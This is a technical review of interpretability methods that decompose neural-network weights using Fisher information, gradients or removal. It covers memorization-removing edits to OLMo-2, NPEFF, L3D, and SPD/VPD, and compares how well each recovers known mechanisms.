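| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
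|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit removed most recitation, including of quotes not used to design it, but raised the model's perplexity by about 20%. SVD did almost as well without any Fisher matrix, so these results are only weak evidence that curvature is what identifies memorized content.

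The advantage of K-FAC over SVD is clearer in the other models. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 still reproduced 27.7% of the quotes after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. The vision transformers had learned from images, 10% of which had random labels. Both edits cut the share of these random labels that the models reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The models gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit and 10.5% before any edit. K-FAC also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while SVD raised it only to 67.8%.

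*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a study published by the interpretability company Goodfire, used a small set of known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove, so its method does not find memorized content entirely on its own.

### What else the edit removed

The K-FAC edit also affected abilities other than recitation. The edited model scored 95–106% of its original results on logical reasoning tests, 93–99% on questions with the answer in an accompanying text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics.

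Much of the edited model's loss in mathematical performance seems to come from arithmetic errors. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning verbatim, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while its score on a test of evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

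Accuracy fell most on rare facts, as the averaging argument predicts. It barely changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds tested. The argument explains the results on arithmetic less well, because addition is not rare. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has memorized some sums, or that exact calculation needs directions with very narrow uses, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

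The low-curvature group therefore contains useful mechanisms as well as memorized passages. Its components share a small average effect on predictions, but we can infer little from this about what each one does. The experiments also remove thousands of components together, so they do not show whether any single component matches a mechanism.

### Which labels the study used

Merullo and colleagues write that they sampled each label from the model's predicted distribution instead of using the true one, because the Fisher is only correct this way and because the method then needs no labelled data. By this account, their matrix is a K-FAC approximation of the true Fisher.

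Other parts of the same paper are less clear. They describe the loss as next-token cross-entropy, which is normally computed against the recorded token. They also write the Fisher as an average over a dataset of input–label pairs, which, read literally, is the empirical Fisher. But they equate that average with the average curvature of the loss, which is correct in general only when the labels are drawn from the model.

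These descriptions are compatible if the cross-entropy is for sampled tokens. The statement about sampling is the most specific, so sampled labels are the most likely reading, but the paper's wording leaves some doubt. Goodfire's remark that the method needs only unlabelled data doesn't show which labels were used for language models, because ordinary text already contains the next tokens. Goodfire has released the code, so anyone can apply the label-shuffling check from the previous section.

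### The exact Fisher in a small image network

Bernstein and colleagues computed the exact true Fisher for each layer of a ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They summed over all ten labels instead of sampling, and did not use Kronecker factors.

They made the network memorize in two ways. In one version they added 500 images of Gaussian noise to the training set, each with a random label. In the other they changed 10% of the training labels to wrong ones. In both cases they trained the network until it classified every training image as labelled, which it could only do by memorizing the noise images or wrong labels.

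They then took one layer at a time and kept only the part of its weights that lies along the top k eigenvectors. In the first layer of the network with noise images, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for near-maximum accuracy on ordinary images, both old and new, but the network then gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as k increased, so the averaging argument does not hold equally well in every layer.

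When some labels were wrong, the result also depended on which images went into the average. When Bernstein and colleagues left out the wrongly labelled images, the top eigenvectors of the third-to-last layer favored correct classification over the memorized labels. The separation was weaker when those images were included, and in an approximation that covered the whole network, the eigenvectors no longer separated the two.

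The wrong labels can only have caused this indirectly, because the true Fisher does not use recorded labels. Training had changed the network's predictions for those images, so their per-input Fishers include the directions the network uses to reproduce the wrong labels. If those images make up a tenth of the dataset and share some of these directions, averaging does little to suppress the shared directions.

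A similar experiment used a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. With few training rules, the model first learned to handle new rules and later memorized the training ones. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same in any other layer made performance worse on both new and training rules.

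### Which inputs contribute to an eigenvector

An eigenvalue does not reveal whether many inputs contribute a little or a few contribute a lot. Bernstein and colleagues separate these cases with the *participation ratio*. For n inputs, let uₖ be the k-th eigenvector of the averaged Fisher. Input i contributes

cᵢₖ = uₖᵀF(xᵢ)uₖ

and the participation ratio of the eigenvector is

Ψₖ = (Σᵢ cᵢₖ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢₖ²)

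Ψₖ is 1 if all inputs contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. If 10 of 100 inputs contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, Ψₖ is 0.1. To measure the contribution of one group, such as the noise images, they sum only that group's contributions in the numerator and leave the denominator unchanged.

Group size strongly affects this restricted ratio. If all 50,500 images contributed equally, the value for the ordinary images would be 10,000 times the value for the 500 noise images, because the formula squares the sum. The change in balance from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones is therefore more informative.

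In the first layer of the network with noise images, the participation ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones. Ordinary images dominated the top eigenvectors, and noise images contributed mainly to the bottom ones, as expected from the averaging argument.

In the network trained with wrong labels, correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed to the Fisher in a constant ratio throughout. This makes sense because wrongly labelled images are still ordinary photographs, which the first layer probably processes like any others. Yet keeping the top eigenvectors of this layer affected the two groups differently, so contributions to the Fisher do not fully predict the effect of removing components. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the Fisher describes the effect of small changes to the weights, while their edit makes a large one.

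They also tested whether each memorized image has directions of its own, by computing the Fisher for a single image and removing its leading eigenvectors from the weights. With ten classes, a single-image Fisher provides at most nine eigenvectors. Removing all nine for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but left accuracy on the ordinary training images at 100%. The noise images therefore share directions, and these directions rank low in the average partly because noise images are only 1% of the data. After the same removal for a wrongly labelled image, the network still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels.

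### Weak but useful features

Bernstein and colleagues also analyze a linear model that shows why removing low eigenvectors can discard useful features. Each of its n training examples has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which have a variance of 1. The barcode says nothing about the correct label, but the model can use it to fit training labels that someone has flipped. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new data by

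σ² d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 200 barcode features, the reduction is about a quarter of the noise variance.

This calculation assumes we know which features are the barcode. Eigenvectors separate an informative feature from the barcode only if the feature's variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.45 in this example. Below that threshold, the eigenvectors mix the two, and removing those with low eigenvalues discards useful information along with the noise. It is best to keep all the eigenvectors when few labels are wrong, and an intermediate number when more are wrong. Something similar may explain why the language-model edit damaged arithmetic and rare facts.

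### What observed labels would change

Bernstein and colleagues used only the true Fisher, so what follows is inference from the weight formulas. A network with 100% training accuracy still gives some observed labels a higher probability than others. When p_y is close to one, the empirical weight, (1 − p_y)², is much smaller than the true weight, which is about 1 − p_y, so the empirical Fisher concentrates the average on the examples the network fits worst.

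Suppose the network gives the observed label a probability of 0.999 on ordinary images and 0.98 on noise images, and noise images are 1% of the data. The table uses the two-class weights and assumes that all logit gradients have the same length. Its last row is for a direction that every image uses equally, so only the weights differ.

| | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one ordinary image | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
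| Weight of one noise image | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| Noise images' share of the total | 17% | 80% |
| Participation ratio of a shared direction | 0.29 | 0.016 |

With the empirical Fisher, the noise images could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and keeping the top eigenvectors would then preserve the memorized content. This depends on the network fitting noise images less tightly than ordinary ones, which is plausible because networks tend to learn shared patterns before they fit noise, but someone would have to measure it. If the network fits both groups equally well, the change of labels affects both groups' contributions equally, and the balance between them stays the same.

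Correcting the wrong labels would have an even larger effect. The true Fisher would stay the same. But the network gives the correct labels of those images a probability close to zero, so each would have an empirical weight close to one. If the network gives every other image's label a probability of 0.999, the 10% with corrected labels would make up more than 99.99% of the empirical Fisher. *Cleaning the data would help only if it meant leaving those images out, as Bernstein and colleagues did.*

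In a language model, using observed labels would probably have the opposite effect on memorized text, because the model predicts that text better than ordinary text. For a recited token with probability 0.99 and an ordinary one with probability 0.5, the ordinary token's weight is about 25 times as large in the true Fisher and 2,500 times as large in the empirical one. Memorized passages would then contribute even less to G and surprising tokens much more, so the top components might reflect the model's errors instead of the mechanisms that most text shares.

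## Components from one matrix per input: what all labels reveal that one label hides

An eigenvector of the averaged Fisher does not show which inputs depend on it, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Matena and Raffel avoid this by factoring the per-input Fishers directly, using NPEFF (Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization). They also ran the same algorithm on gradients for a single label, and comparing the two is the most direct test so far of how the choice of labels affects a decomposition.

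### How NPEFF works

The method has five steps:

1. For each input, compute a table G(x) with one row per label. The row for label y is √p_θ(y|x) g(x, y), so F(x) = G(x)ᵀG(x). This low-rank form is exact, but it needs only as many rows as there are labels.
2. Compress each row to about 16,000 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between rows.
3. Scale each input's matrix to a Frobenius norm of one.
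4. Find vectors hⱼ and non-negative coefficients Wᵢⱼ that bring Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ as close as possible to F(xᵢ) across all inputs.
5. Undo the compression, which turns each hⱼ into a direction in the network's actual weights.

Step 4 alternates between improving the vectors by gradient descent and updating the coefficients with the rule

Wᵢⱼ ← Wᵢⱼ · hⱼᵀF(xᵢ)hⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ(hₖᵀhⱼ)²

The numerator is the input's actual sensitivity to hⱼ, and the denominator is the sensitivity that the current components account for. The coefficient grows if the components account for too little and shrinks if they account for too much. The rule never produces a negative coefficient, but a coefficient that reaches zero stays there. Matena and Raffel therefore train the vectors alone for 1,000 steps before updating the coefficients.

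Several components can have positive coefficients for the same input, so the method allows a prediction to depend on several mechanisms at once.

Step 5 looks impossible at first, because 16,000 numbers cannot determine hundreds of millions of weights. It relies on *compressed sensing*, which can recover a long vector from a short projection if most of the vector's entries are close to zero. If A is the projection, the method looks for the vector u that minimizes

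‖u‖₁ + ‖Au − h‖² / (2μ)

The first term sums the absolute values of the entries, so it favors vectors with few large entries. The second keeps the projection of u close to h, and μ sets the balance between them. Matena and Raffel expect each component to involve few weights, because most weights in a large network barely affect any given prediction. Nothing guarantees this, so they test the recovered directions by moving the weights along them.

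The first version of the method, *NPEFF* (2023), used cruder shortcuts. It kept only the largest entries of each matrix, and for an image classifier with 1,000 classes it dropped every class with a probability below 0.3%. The low-rank form worked badly on that classifier, which the paper tentatively attributes to matrices with many directions losing too much information. The revised version uses random projections instead. The 2023 version also applied the method to a small network compiled from a known program, and 30 of the 32 components matched a concept in the program.

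### The same algorithm with one label

G-NPEFF replaces G(x) with a single row, the predicted-class gradient, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Matena and Raffel compared the two methods on SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, using three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (2 classes), the topic of questions from Yahoo Answers (10 classes), and the purpose of requests to a digital assistant (151 classes).

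Each component was judged by the 16 inputs with the highest coefficients for it. The first measure is the share of components whose top 16 inputs all have the same predicted label. The second is the share whose top 16 inputs all have the same true label but not all the same predicted label.

| Task | Same prediction, NPEFF | Same prediction, G-NPEFF | Same true label only, NPEFF | Same true label only, G-NPEFF |
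|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 69.1% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Topics, 10 classes | 35.7% | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| Requests, 151 classes | 22.9% | 87.1% | 20.5% | 1.8% |

The two methods had to tie with two classes. They were factoring the same matrices, because scaled two-class matrices are identical for every label choice. The small differences come from random starting points and rounding. Five NPEFF runs with different random seeds ranged from 69.1% to 71.7% on the first measure. In GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, the two methods scored exactly the same on the sentiment task. The tie is a good check on the software, but only the other two tasks provide evidence about labels.

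Meaningless components would also score low on the first measure, so a low score isn't a good sign in itself. Matena and Raffel expect a mixture of scores, because the top inputs for a mechanism that usually decides the answer should share a prediction, while those for a mechanism that others often outweigh should not. With G-NPEFF, nearly every component in the larger tasks belongs to a single predicted class.

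The second measure is better evidence because neither method uses the true labels. If all 16 inputs share a true label but their predictions differ, the model must have got at least one wrong. Such a component seems to respond to information that is relevant to the correct answer but did not always determine the prediction. NPEFF found about 105 of these among its 512 components for the 151-class task, and G-NPEFF found 9. For the ten topics, the counts were about 39 and 7 out of 2,048, so NPEFF's advantage there is based on a small number of components.

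The measure can find such components only where the model makes mistakes. A more accurate model would score lower even if its predictions depended on just as many mechanisms, so the percentages can be used to compare methods on one model and task, but not to compare tasks.

The dog-walking example from the section on computing the true Fisher shows how one label loses a mechanism. The model gives "vet" a probability of 0.7, and "park", "beach" and "groomer" share the rest. After scaling, the measured sensitivities are:

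| Scaled matrix | Vet against park | Beach against groomer |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher, all labels | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Predicted-class gradient, "vet" | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Both matrices contain the mechanism that moves probability between the two leading words. The sensitivity to the other mechanism is about ten times smaller in the predicted-class version, so a factorization would probably not assign a component to it.

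The result held for a larger version of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters. On the ten topics, 20.9% of its NPEFF components and 89.8% of its G-NPEFF components had top inputs with a single prediction, while 1.4% of NPEFF components and 0.1% of G-NPEFF components met the second condition. For GPT-2 Medium, 4.3% of NPEFF components and 0.2% of G-NPEFF components met the second condition.

Using all labels also takes more compute. For the ten-topic task, one graphics card took about 3.5 seconds per input to compute the matrices and 0.4 seconds to compute the gradients. For 100,000 inputs, that is roughly 97 hours versus 11. Matena and Raffel recommend the faster method if there are few classes or the model is nearly certain of most predictions.

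The advice about certainty needs a qualification, because scaling removes the effect of certainty on a matrix's size. Suppose a model gives one label a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, and the logit gradients are orthogonal and equally long. The true Fisher's second direction, which moves probability between the two unlikely labels, is still about a third as strong as the first. The gradient for the likely label has no component in that second direction. However, a mechanism that chooses between two very unlikely answers may not be useful.

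### Sampling labels instead of combining them

For the 151-class task, NPEFF used eight random combinations of the labels and kept the four strongest directions. Matena and Raffel repeated the experiment with eight sampled labels instead.

With sampling, 11.3% of components had top inputs with the same true label but different predictions, compared with 20.5% for random combinations and 1.8% for the single predicted label. Sampling therefore gives about half of the improvement that random combinations give over the single predicted label. Matena and Raffel suggest that sampling misses mechanisms that favor the correct label when the model gives that label a low probability.

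The gap was similar on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions where the possible labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary. The share of components with a single predicted token was 18.7% with sampling and 27.4% with combinations. The second measure doesn't apply because this task has no fixed classes.

Keeping only a few directions per input seems to do little harm. On TriviaQA, each component in one decomposition was matched to the most similar component in another run, using the cosine similarity of their coefficients. Cutting 16 directions to 4 gave an average similarity of 0.87 to the full version, while changing only the random seed gave 0.89. A single direction, taken from all 16 combinations, still gave 0.75. Having all labels contribute to the directions may therefore matter more than having many directions per input.

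The components vary somewhat between runs. With 512 components, the matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 for the sentiment task and 0.91 for the 151-class task. The coefficients agreed less well, at 0.61 and 0.81. There is also no obvious right number of components. When Matena and Raffel used more, general components tended to split into specialized ones.

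### Do the components have recognizable themes?

Two people judged whether groups of five inputs from the topic task and TriviaQA had a common theme. Half the groups were the top inputs of NPEFF components, and half were random. The raters answered "yes" or "maybe" for 78% of the component groups in the topic task and 90% in TriviaQA, but for at most 3% of the random groups. They agreed about 90% of the time. Typical themes were losing weight quickly and the year a famous person died.

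This is good evidence that NPEFF groups inputs in a meaningful way, but it doesn't show whether the label choice matters, because the raters saw no G-NPEFF components. Random groups are also an easy comparison, since many ways of sorting questions would bring together those about London Underground lines.

A theme can also describe a component incompletely. The top inputs of one sentiment component praised a director or actor, and the average coefficient for the top 128 reviews was 0.192. It fell to 0.014 when Matena and Raffel had a language model rewrite the reviews as negative ones, and to 0.094 when the names were removed. But they could easily write new reviews that praised famous directors and actors and had a coefficient of exactly zero. Either the component responds to something narrower than its theme, or the model processes those reviews differently.

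In the topic task, another component responded to questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" Changing "favorite" to "least favorite" in its top inputs reduced the average coefficient only from 0.259 to 0.196, while changing it to "preferred" reduced it to 0.109. The smaller drop for "least favorite" makes sense for a model that identifies topics, since a question about the least favorite song is still about music.

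Matena and Raffel also used the components to study *in-context learning*, in which a model gets better at a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of the film reviews correctly without examples and 91.6% with six. They then built a simple classifier from the components they had found without examples. Each component voted for the true label that most of its top inputs shared, weighted by its coefficient for the new review. The classifier was correct on 88.7% of reviews and gave the same answer as the six-example model on 89.0%.

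They infer that the examples mostly help the model make better use of abilities it already has. The components are clearly better than the model's own answers at separating positive from negative reviews. However, the classifier learned whether each component indicates a positive or negative review from the true labels of up to 8,192 reviews, far more than the six in the prompt, so a similar accuracy doesn't show that the model does the same thing internally. G-NPEFF scored 88.6%, as expected with two classes.

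### Moving the weights along a component

If a component matches a mechanism, moving the weights along its direction should change the predictions for its top inputs much more than for other inputs. To test this, Matena and Raffel removed most of the direction's overlap with other components, moved the weights a fixed distance each way along it, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The table gives the average divergence for the top 16 inputs divided by the average for random inputs, using whichever way had the larger ratio.

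| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Topics, 10 classes | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| Requests, 151 classes | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| TriviaQA, full vocabulary | 45.1 | 51.1 |

These ratios are strong evidence that the directions are real. The top inputs were no more sensitive to weight changes in general than random inputs, and their unscaled Fisher matrices were, if anything, slightly smaller. The result also shows that compressed sensing recovered directions that work in the original network.

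G-NPEFF was slightly more selective in every row, but the difference isn't reliable. With two classes, it can only be noise. On the 151-class task, NPEFF's ratio ranged from 9.4 to 21.6 across five random seeds, a range far wider than the gap between the methods. In GPT-2 Medium, NPEFF was more selective than G-NPEFF on the ten topics (34.4 against 30.6).

Matena and Raffel attribute the lead to what each method finds. The predicted-class gradient favors mechanisms that affect the most likely label. These tend to dominate the prediction on their top inputs, so disturbing one changes the output a great deal. Disturbing a mechanism that supports the second or third most likely label changes the output less because that mechanism has less influence.

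If they are right, a decomposition can score higher on selectivity by missing the weaker mechanisms. A method that returned only the dominant mechanism for each class would score very well. Selectivity is therefore a good check of whether an individual component matters to its top inputs, but a poor way to choose between decompositions unless one also checks how many mechanisms each leaves out.

### What observed labels might do

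G-NPEFF uses predicted labels, so it doesn't test the empirical Fisher, which uses recorded labels. The two give the same matrix for an input whenever the model's top prediction is the recorded label. They differ on the inputs the model gets wrong, which are the ones the second measure depends on.

Suppose a request's true label is "pay bill", but the model predicts "bill due". The predicted-class gradient shows how to make "bill due" more likely, and "pay bill" contributes to it only in proportion to the probability the model gives it. The observed-label gradient shows how to make "pay bill" more likely, so it would probably reveal more of any mechanism that favors the correct answer.

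Matena and Raffel did not run this version, and their second measure would not test it fairly. With observed labels, two inputs that share a recorded label would have more similar gradients just because the label is used to compute them. A factorization could then group the inputs together even if the model processed them quite differently, and that grouping would score well on the second measure. A fair test would have to rely on something other than the labels, such as weight changes or a network with known mechanisms.

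### Clustering the gradients of confident predictions

An earlier method uses observed labels, but only on inputs where the choice matters less. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills, each either present or absent. To look for these skills, they computed the gradient of the loss for each of 10,000 tokens, scaled every gradient to unit length, and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters with similar gradients. They used the smallest Pythia language model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers.

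They chose only tokens with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above about 0.9. They did this because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for predicting it, and because tokens with very low loss seemed more likely to depend on a single skill. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, because their method had trouble grouping them.

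This restriction avoids the main problem with observed labels, because the recorded token is always the model's top prediction. But it also excludes the model's mistakes and its uncertain predictions, where several labels matter. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero are by far the most common, but that the model's average loss comes mostly from tokens it predicts badly.

Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason, and one contained the next numbers in various numerical sequences. But clustering puts each token in exactly one group, which assumes that each prediction uses only one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this "likely unrealistic". The loss on most tokens fell in several stages from smaller to larger Pythia models, which suggests that several skills contribute to those predictions.

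They also tried the method on a small network that had learned 500 artificial subtasks, some much more common than others. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. However, the cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.1, while the true exponent for the subtask frequencies was 1.4. Gradient similarity therefore contains information about which inputs share a mechanism, but clustering inputs by it misrepresented how common the subtasks were, even though the subtasks were completely separate.

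Matena and Raffel included a version of gradient clustering in their comparison, using predicted-class gradients for all inputs. In the three classification tasks, 97% to 100% of the clusters had top inputs that all shared a prediction, and none had top inputs that shared a true label but not a prediction. On the sentiment task, moving the weights in the direction of a cluster's center affected its top inputs 3.8 times as much as random inputs, compared with 16.9 times for G-NPEFF. Both methods use the same gradients, so the factorization accounts for much of NPEFF's success on that task.

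The sign of the gradients may be part of the explanation. For input A in the two-weight network, the gradients for "yes" and "no" point in opposite directions, so a clustering method treats them as completely different even though their scaled outer products are identical. Factoring outer products can therefore group inputs that use the same mechanism to reach different answers, whereas clustering gradients tends to separate them.

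### Using another input's output as the label

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), a method by Chrisman and colleagues, factors gradients of the difference between the model's output for one input and a reference output, r, which comes from another input. It uses neither the recorded label nor the model's predictive distribution for the same input. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the average output over the dataset as the reference, but worried that a uniform output would ignore the training data and that an average might not resemble any real output. All three choices seemed to work in early trials, but those trials were not rigorous.

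In terms of the formulas in this report, a reference output is a soft label. If the difference is the KL divergence from r to the prediction p, its gradient at the logits is p − r, so r takes the place of the one-hot vector, apart from the sign. Each pair of inputs gives only one direction, but an input paired with many references gives many. The average of their outer products at the logits is

Cov(r) + (p − r̄)(p − r̄)ᵀ

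where r̄ is the average reference output. The weight of a direction therefore depends on how much the network's outputs vary across the dataset, and not on how uncertain the model is about this input.

Both Fishers give very little weight to confident predictions, and random references solve this problem. Take a two-class model that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 on every input and prefers each label half the time. Under the true Fisher, each input has a weight of 0.0099. With random references, half of the references agree with the prediction and contribute nothing, and the other half differ from it by 0.98, so the average weight is 0.98²/2 ≈ 0.48.

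A reference can also hide a mechanism. In the drinks example, the model gives "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 0.4 each. If the reference comes from an unrelated sentence and gives the two words equal probability, the gradient does not reflect the mechanism that moves probability between them, even though the prediction is most sensitive to that mechanism. Randomly chosen sentences will often be unrelated, so L3D may be better at finding what distinguishes an input from the rest of the dataset than at finding what decides between its likely continuations.

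L3D finds components by learning one transformation from gradients to component strengths and another back to gradients. It keeps only the largest 10% of the strengths in each batch and trains both transformations to reproduce the original gradients as closely as possible. Each component consists of low-rank changes to the network's weight matrices. The *reconstruction error* is the size of the part of the gradients that the components don't reproduce, relative to the size of the gradients.

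Chrisman and colleagues first tested it on small networks that they had designed to have separate mechanisms:

| Network | What L3D found | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | One component per input | 19% |
| Computes weighted sums of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | One component per input | 6.4% |
| Squares each of 5 inputs | One component per input | 32% |

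In the second network, the mechanisms for different inputs share weights. L3D still separated them, and the multipliers that Chrisman and colleagues read from the components closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). In another network, inputs were active only in groups of five, and L3D found a component for each group.

The errors are fairly large for networks this simple, but they don't necessarily mean the components are wrong. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between inputs that share two hidden units. They attribute the squaring network's error to their own settings, because keeping 10% of the strengths with five components allows an average of half a component per input, which is too few to reproduce every gradient.

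Moving the weights along one component mostly changed the output for the inputs that used it. In the copying network, a large enough step switched the mechanism off entirely. In the squaring network, large steps also affected other inputs, though much less than the intended ones. These results are reassuring for a method based on local gradients, but mechanisms in large networks may interact more.

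Chrisman and colleagues also split one block from each of two real networks into 100 components. For an attention block in a language model trained on children's stories, the reconstruction error was 40%, but most components seemed to have a recognizable role, such as completing "Once upon" or predicting the word after "shook his". The error was lower for a block in an image classifier, at 23%, but many of its components were harder to interpret and 40% were never active. The study did not directly compare its method with a Fisher-based one, so it is still unclear whether another input's output is a better label than the ones the model predicts.

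## Whether Fisher-based components match known mechanisms

Keeping or deleting Fisher-based components has recognizable effects on a network, and the inputs that depend on a component often share a theme. Neither result shows that the components are the parts the network uses, even when they come from the true Fisher. A stricter test needs networks whose mechanisms researchers know from other evidence. Most of these tests use a competing approach to parameter decomposition, which removes components instead of measuring the effects of small weight changes.

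### Finding components by removal

Bushnaq and colleagues call their version adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It extends an earlier method that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). Both methods work as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called *subcomponents*. They don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
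2. Train small extra networks (in VPD, one large one) to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g for each input. This is 0 if the subcomponent can be removed without changing the output and 1 if it has to stay.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. An unimportant subcomponent can then take any strength from zero to full, while an important one stays at full strength.
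4. Compare the altered network's output with the original's. Training reduces this difference while also pushing the causal importances toward zero, so that each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.

SPD draws r at random. VPD also searches for the values of r that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why removing all the unimportant components at once isn't a sufficient test. A decomposition could contain one made-up component per training input, each able to reproduce the output for that input alone. It would pass the test, although it is only a lookup table. Leaving some of the other components partly switched on would disturb the output and expose the problem.

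For language models, removal-based methods use the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, so they don't need observed labels. They therefore measure the same kind of effect as the true Fisher, but over much larger changes.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and each position in a text needed about 205 of them. With random values of r, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute.

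The decomposition was less robust to deliberate attacks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging values of r, the KL divergence was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still ruin the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because a long enough search can exploit random interference between unused parts.

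### Small networks with known mechanisms

One of the networks used to test SPD takes 100 numbers, few of which are nonzero at once, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. It has 50 neurons, so the 100 functions have to share them. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. In versions with two or three layers, each function's neurons are spread across the layers, and SPD found a subcomponent for the function in each layer. The subcomponents for one function belong to the same mechanism, so a further step has to group them.

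The mechanisms treated as known are less certain for the matrix leading out of the neurons. An earlier method split it into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together and act as a single part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD's result is correct and attribute the earlier one to a badly chosen setting.

### Ten ways of grouping subcomponents

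Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tests whether Fisher information helps with the grouping step. It appears on Goodfire's website and includes the VPD language model, so it probably dates from spring 2026 or later. Mayner predicted in advance that a measure called Fisher cosine would group subcomponents better than *co-activation*, which treats two subcomponents as similar if their causal importances are high on the same inputs.

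The test used 20 small trained networks, 15 decomposed with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner worked out the correct groups from the networks' weights, then grouped the subcomponents using ten similarity measures. Mayner gave each method the correct number of groups.

The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together, and corrects for chance:

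(shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance) / (maximum shared pairs − shared pairs expected by chance)

The maximum here is the average number of pairs in the two groupings. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores 0 on average. For example, suppose six subcomponents form three true pairs, and a method returns three pairs, one of them correct. Random pairing would get 0.6 pairs right on average, so the index is (1 − 0.6)/(3 − 0.6), or about 0.17.

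The table also gives a pair score, which doesn't depend on the grouping step. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the same mechanism looks more similar than a randomly chosen pair from different mechanisms, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
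| Tangent-field (another gradient-based measure) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Identity-G (ignores output directions) | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Co-activation recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly, but Fisher cosine did no better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them was 0.99 to 1.02, which is clear evidence against Mayner's prediction.

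K-FAC scored 0.25 overall, but it averaged 0.80 on the VPD networks and only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. Its high pair score shows that it contains a lot of information about the mechanisms, but grouping is hard when correct pairs are rare. For example, if 200 subcomponents form 100 correct pairs, there are 19,800 incorrect ones. With a pair score of 0.94, a correct pair would still look less similar, on average, than more than 1,000 incorrect ones.

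### What the Fisher measures compared

In the results, Mayner describes Fisher cosine as a measure of "output-gradient geometry" but gives no formula for it or for conditional Fisher. A cosine compares directions and ignores size, so the measure probably shows whether two subcomponents push an output the same way. It is unclear from the results whether that output is the network's final output or a single layer's.

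This matters because each function in these networks has its own final output. Subcomponents of the same function should mainly affect that output, so comparing subcomponents by their effects on the outputs should separate the functions fairly well. Comparing their effects on the neurons would be much less informative, because the functions share neurons. A score at chance level may therefore reflect this particular measure more than the information in the full Fisher matrix.

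The results also don't specify which labels the gradients used. These networks train on squared error, so if the gradients used the recorded targets, the comparison would mostly reflect inputs on which the network still makes errors.

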